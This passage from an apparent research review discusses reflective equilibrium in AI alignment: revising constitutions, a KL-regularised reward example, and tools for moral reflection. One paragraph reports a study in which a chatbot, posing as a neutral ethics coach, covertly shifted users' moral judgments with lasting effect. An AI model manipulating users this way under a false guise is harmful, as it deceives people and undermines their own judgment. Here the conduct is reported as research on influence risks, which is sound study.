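The main practical change would be to allow revision of the constitution as well as the answers. Currently, when an answer conflicts with the constitution, the answer usually has to change. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), for example, includes a prompt for a model to keep or revise a reply in light of the constitution, with no option to revise the constitution. Brophy wants developers to treat surprising answers, and failures that testers deliberately provoke, as possible reasons to rewrite the principles too. Software would score how well judgments, principles and theories fit together, and persistent conflicts would trigger a review with human oversight.

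Brophy would also have people from varied backgrounds judge specific scenarios, to test a draft constitution before developers use it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests a way to do this. Members of the public would choose principles and then use them to decide sample cases, which would show what they meant by the principles. Neither paper tests its proposal. Brophy accepts that language models have no moral beliefs of their own to bring into equilibrium, so the designers would do the reflecting.

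Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, regard numerical optimization as a useful analogy for reflective equilibrium but deny that it fully amounts to the same thing. Optimization looks for the best solution to an objective that someone has already specified, whereas reflective equilibrium revises the principles and judgments themselves. One of their examples is an AI legal adviser that breaks a client's confidence if the danger to others is great enough. To change how great the danger must be, developers could train the adviser to maximize

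R = αR_prof − βD_KL(π‖π_ref)

R_prof increases as the adviser's behavior more closely matches the threshold the developers want. D_KL measures how far its behavior π has moved from its earlier behavior π_ref, and α and β set the balance between the two terms. The D_KL term works much like faithfulness. But the developers choose the threshold beforehand, and the training cannot show whether they chose badly.

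This criticism applies only partly to the 2021 model, which revises both principles and judgments but not its weights or its pool of sentences. A tool could also let the user add principles and change the weights during a session.

### Help and influence

The argument for reflection tools is that people think of too few cases on their own and can miss conflicts among their views. The studies of PolicyCraft and Botender offer some support, but they involved groups writing rules. Software developers who used *PerspectiveCoach* (2026), a tool for thinking about values in design, rated it 4.7 out of 5 on average for helping them consider other perspectives. This rating measures how reflective they felt, which may differ from how well they reflected.

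Other studies of individuals concern personal choices. In *Why This and Not That?* (2026), 62 people facing a big life decision wrote down all their thoughts alone before continuing with a chatbot, so the researchers could see what each person had thought of unaided. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) compares two versions of an assistant, one of which keeps a profile of the user's thinking and uses it to choose questions. The assistant does not give advice, which might seem to protect the user's own judgment.

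A chatbot can influence people without giving advice. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to pose as a neutral ethics coach while subtly pushing users' ratings of an immoral act up or down. The chatbot had five minutes and was instructed to use questions and comparisons, for instance about whether the harm was foreseeable. As the title indicates, the changes lasted. Two preregistered studies in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examine whether such influence persists for weeks and affects views on real policies.

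Giving users reasons may not protect them from a tool's influence either. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT's advice about sacrificing one life to save five swayed people whether or not it included an argument.

Some designs try to preserve the user's judgment. *ASIDE* (2026), a tool for couples reflecting on a conflict, requires the same deliberate action to accept an AI suggestion as to change it, so that agreeing isn't easier. A moral reflection tool could do the same, but first have users write down their verdicts and reasons without help.

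A tool also doesn't have to break ties. In the secrets example, it could show both equilibria, with a note that the choice between them is random. This is harder on larger topics, where there may be too many equilibria to compare.

Scores such as 0.961 suggest more precision than the user's answers can support. The tool could instead report how much the weights would have to change to alter a comparison. In the secrets example, treating the four verdicts as the theory scores higher than giving one of them up only if faithfulness has more than nine times the weight of systematicity. Such a ratio is more informative than a decimal score, although few users will have a firm view about it.

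*Reflective Equilibria and the Hunt for a Formalized Pragmatism*, a forum post, proposes software that would map a user's moral views, flag conflicts and point out when many of the views depend on a single source. The post warns that people could use these maps to justify their biases, or trust a popular map over their own opinion. Friends, teachers and books influence people too, but a popular tool could push many users in the same direction at once.

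Developers could reduce this risk by randomizing the order and wording of cases. A user could also repeat a session some weeks later with a different order and see which verdicts stay the same. This would expose some accidental influences, but not a bias in the principles the tool offers, since every session would use the same ones.
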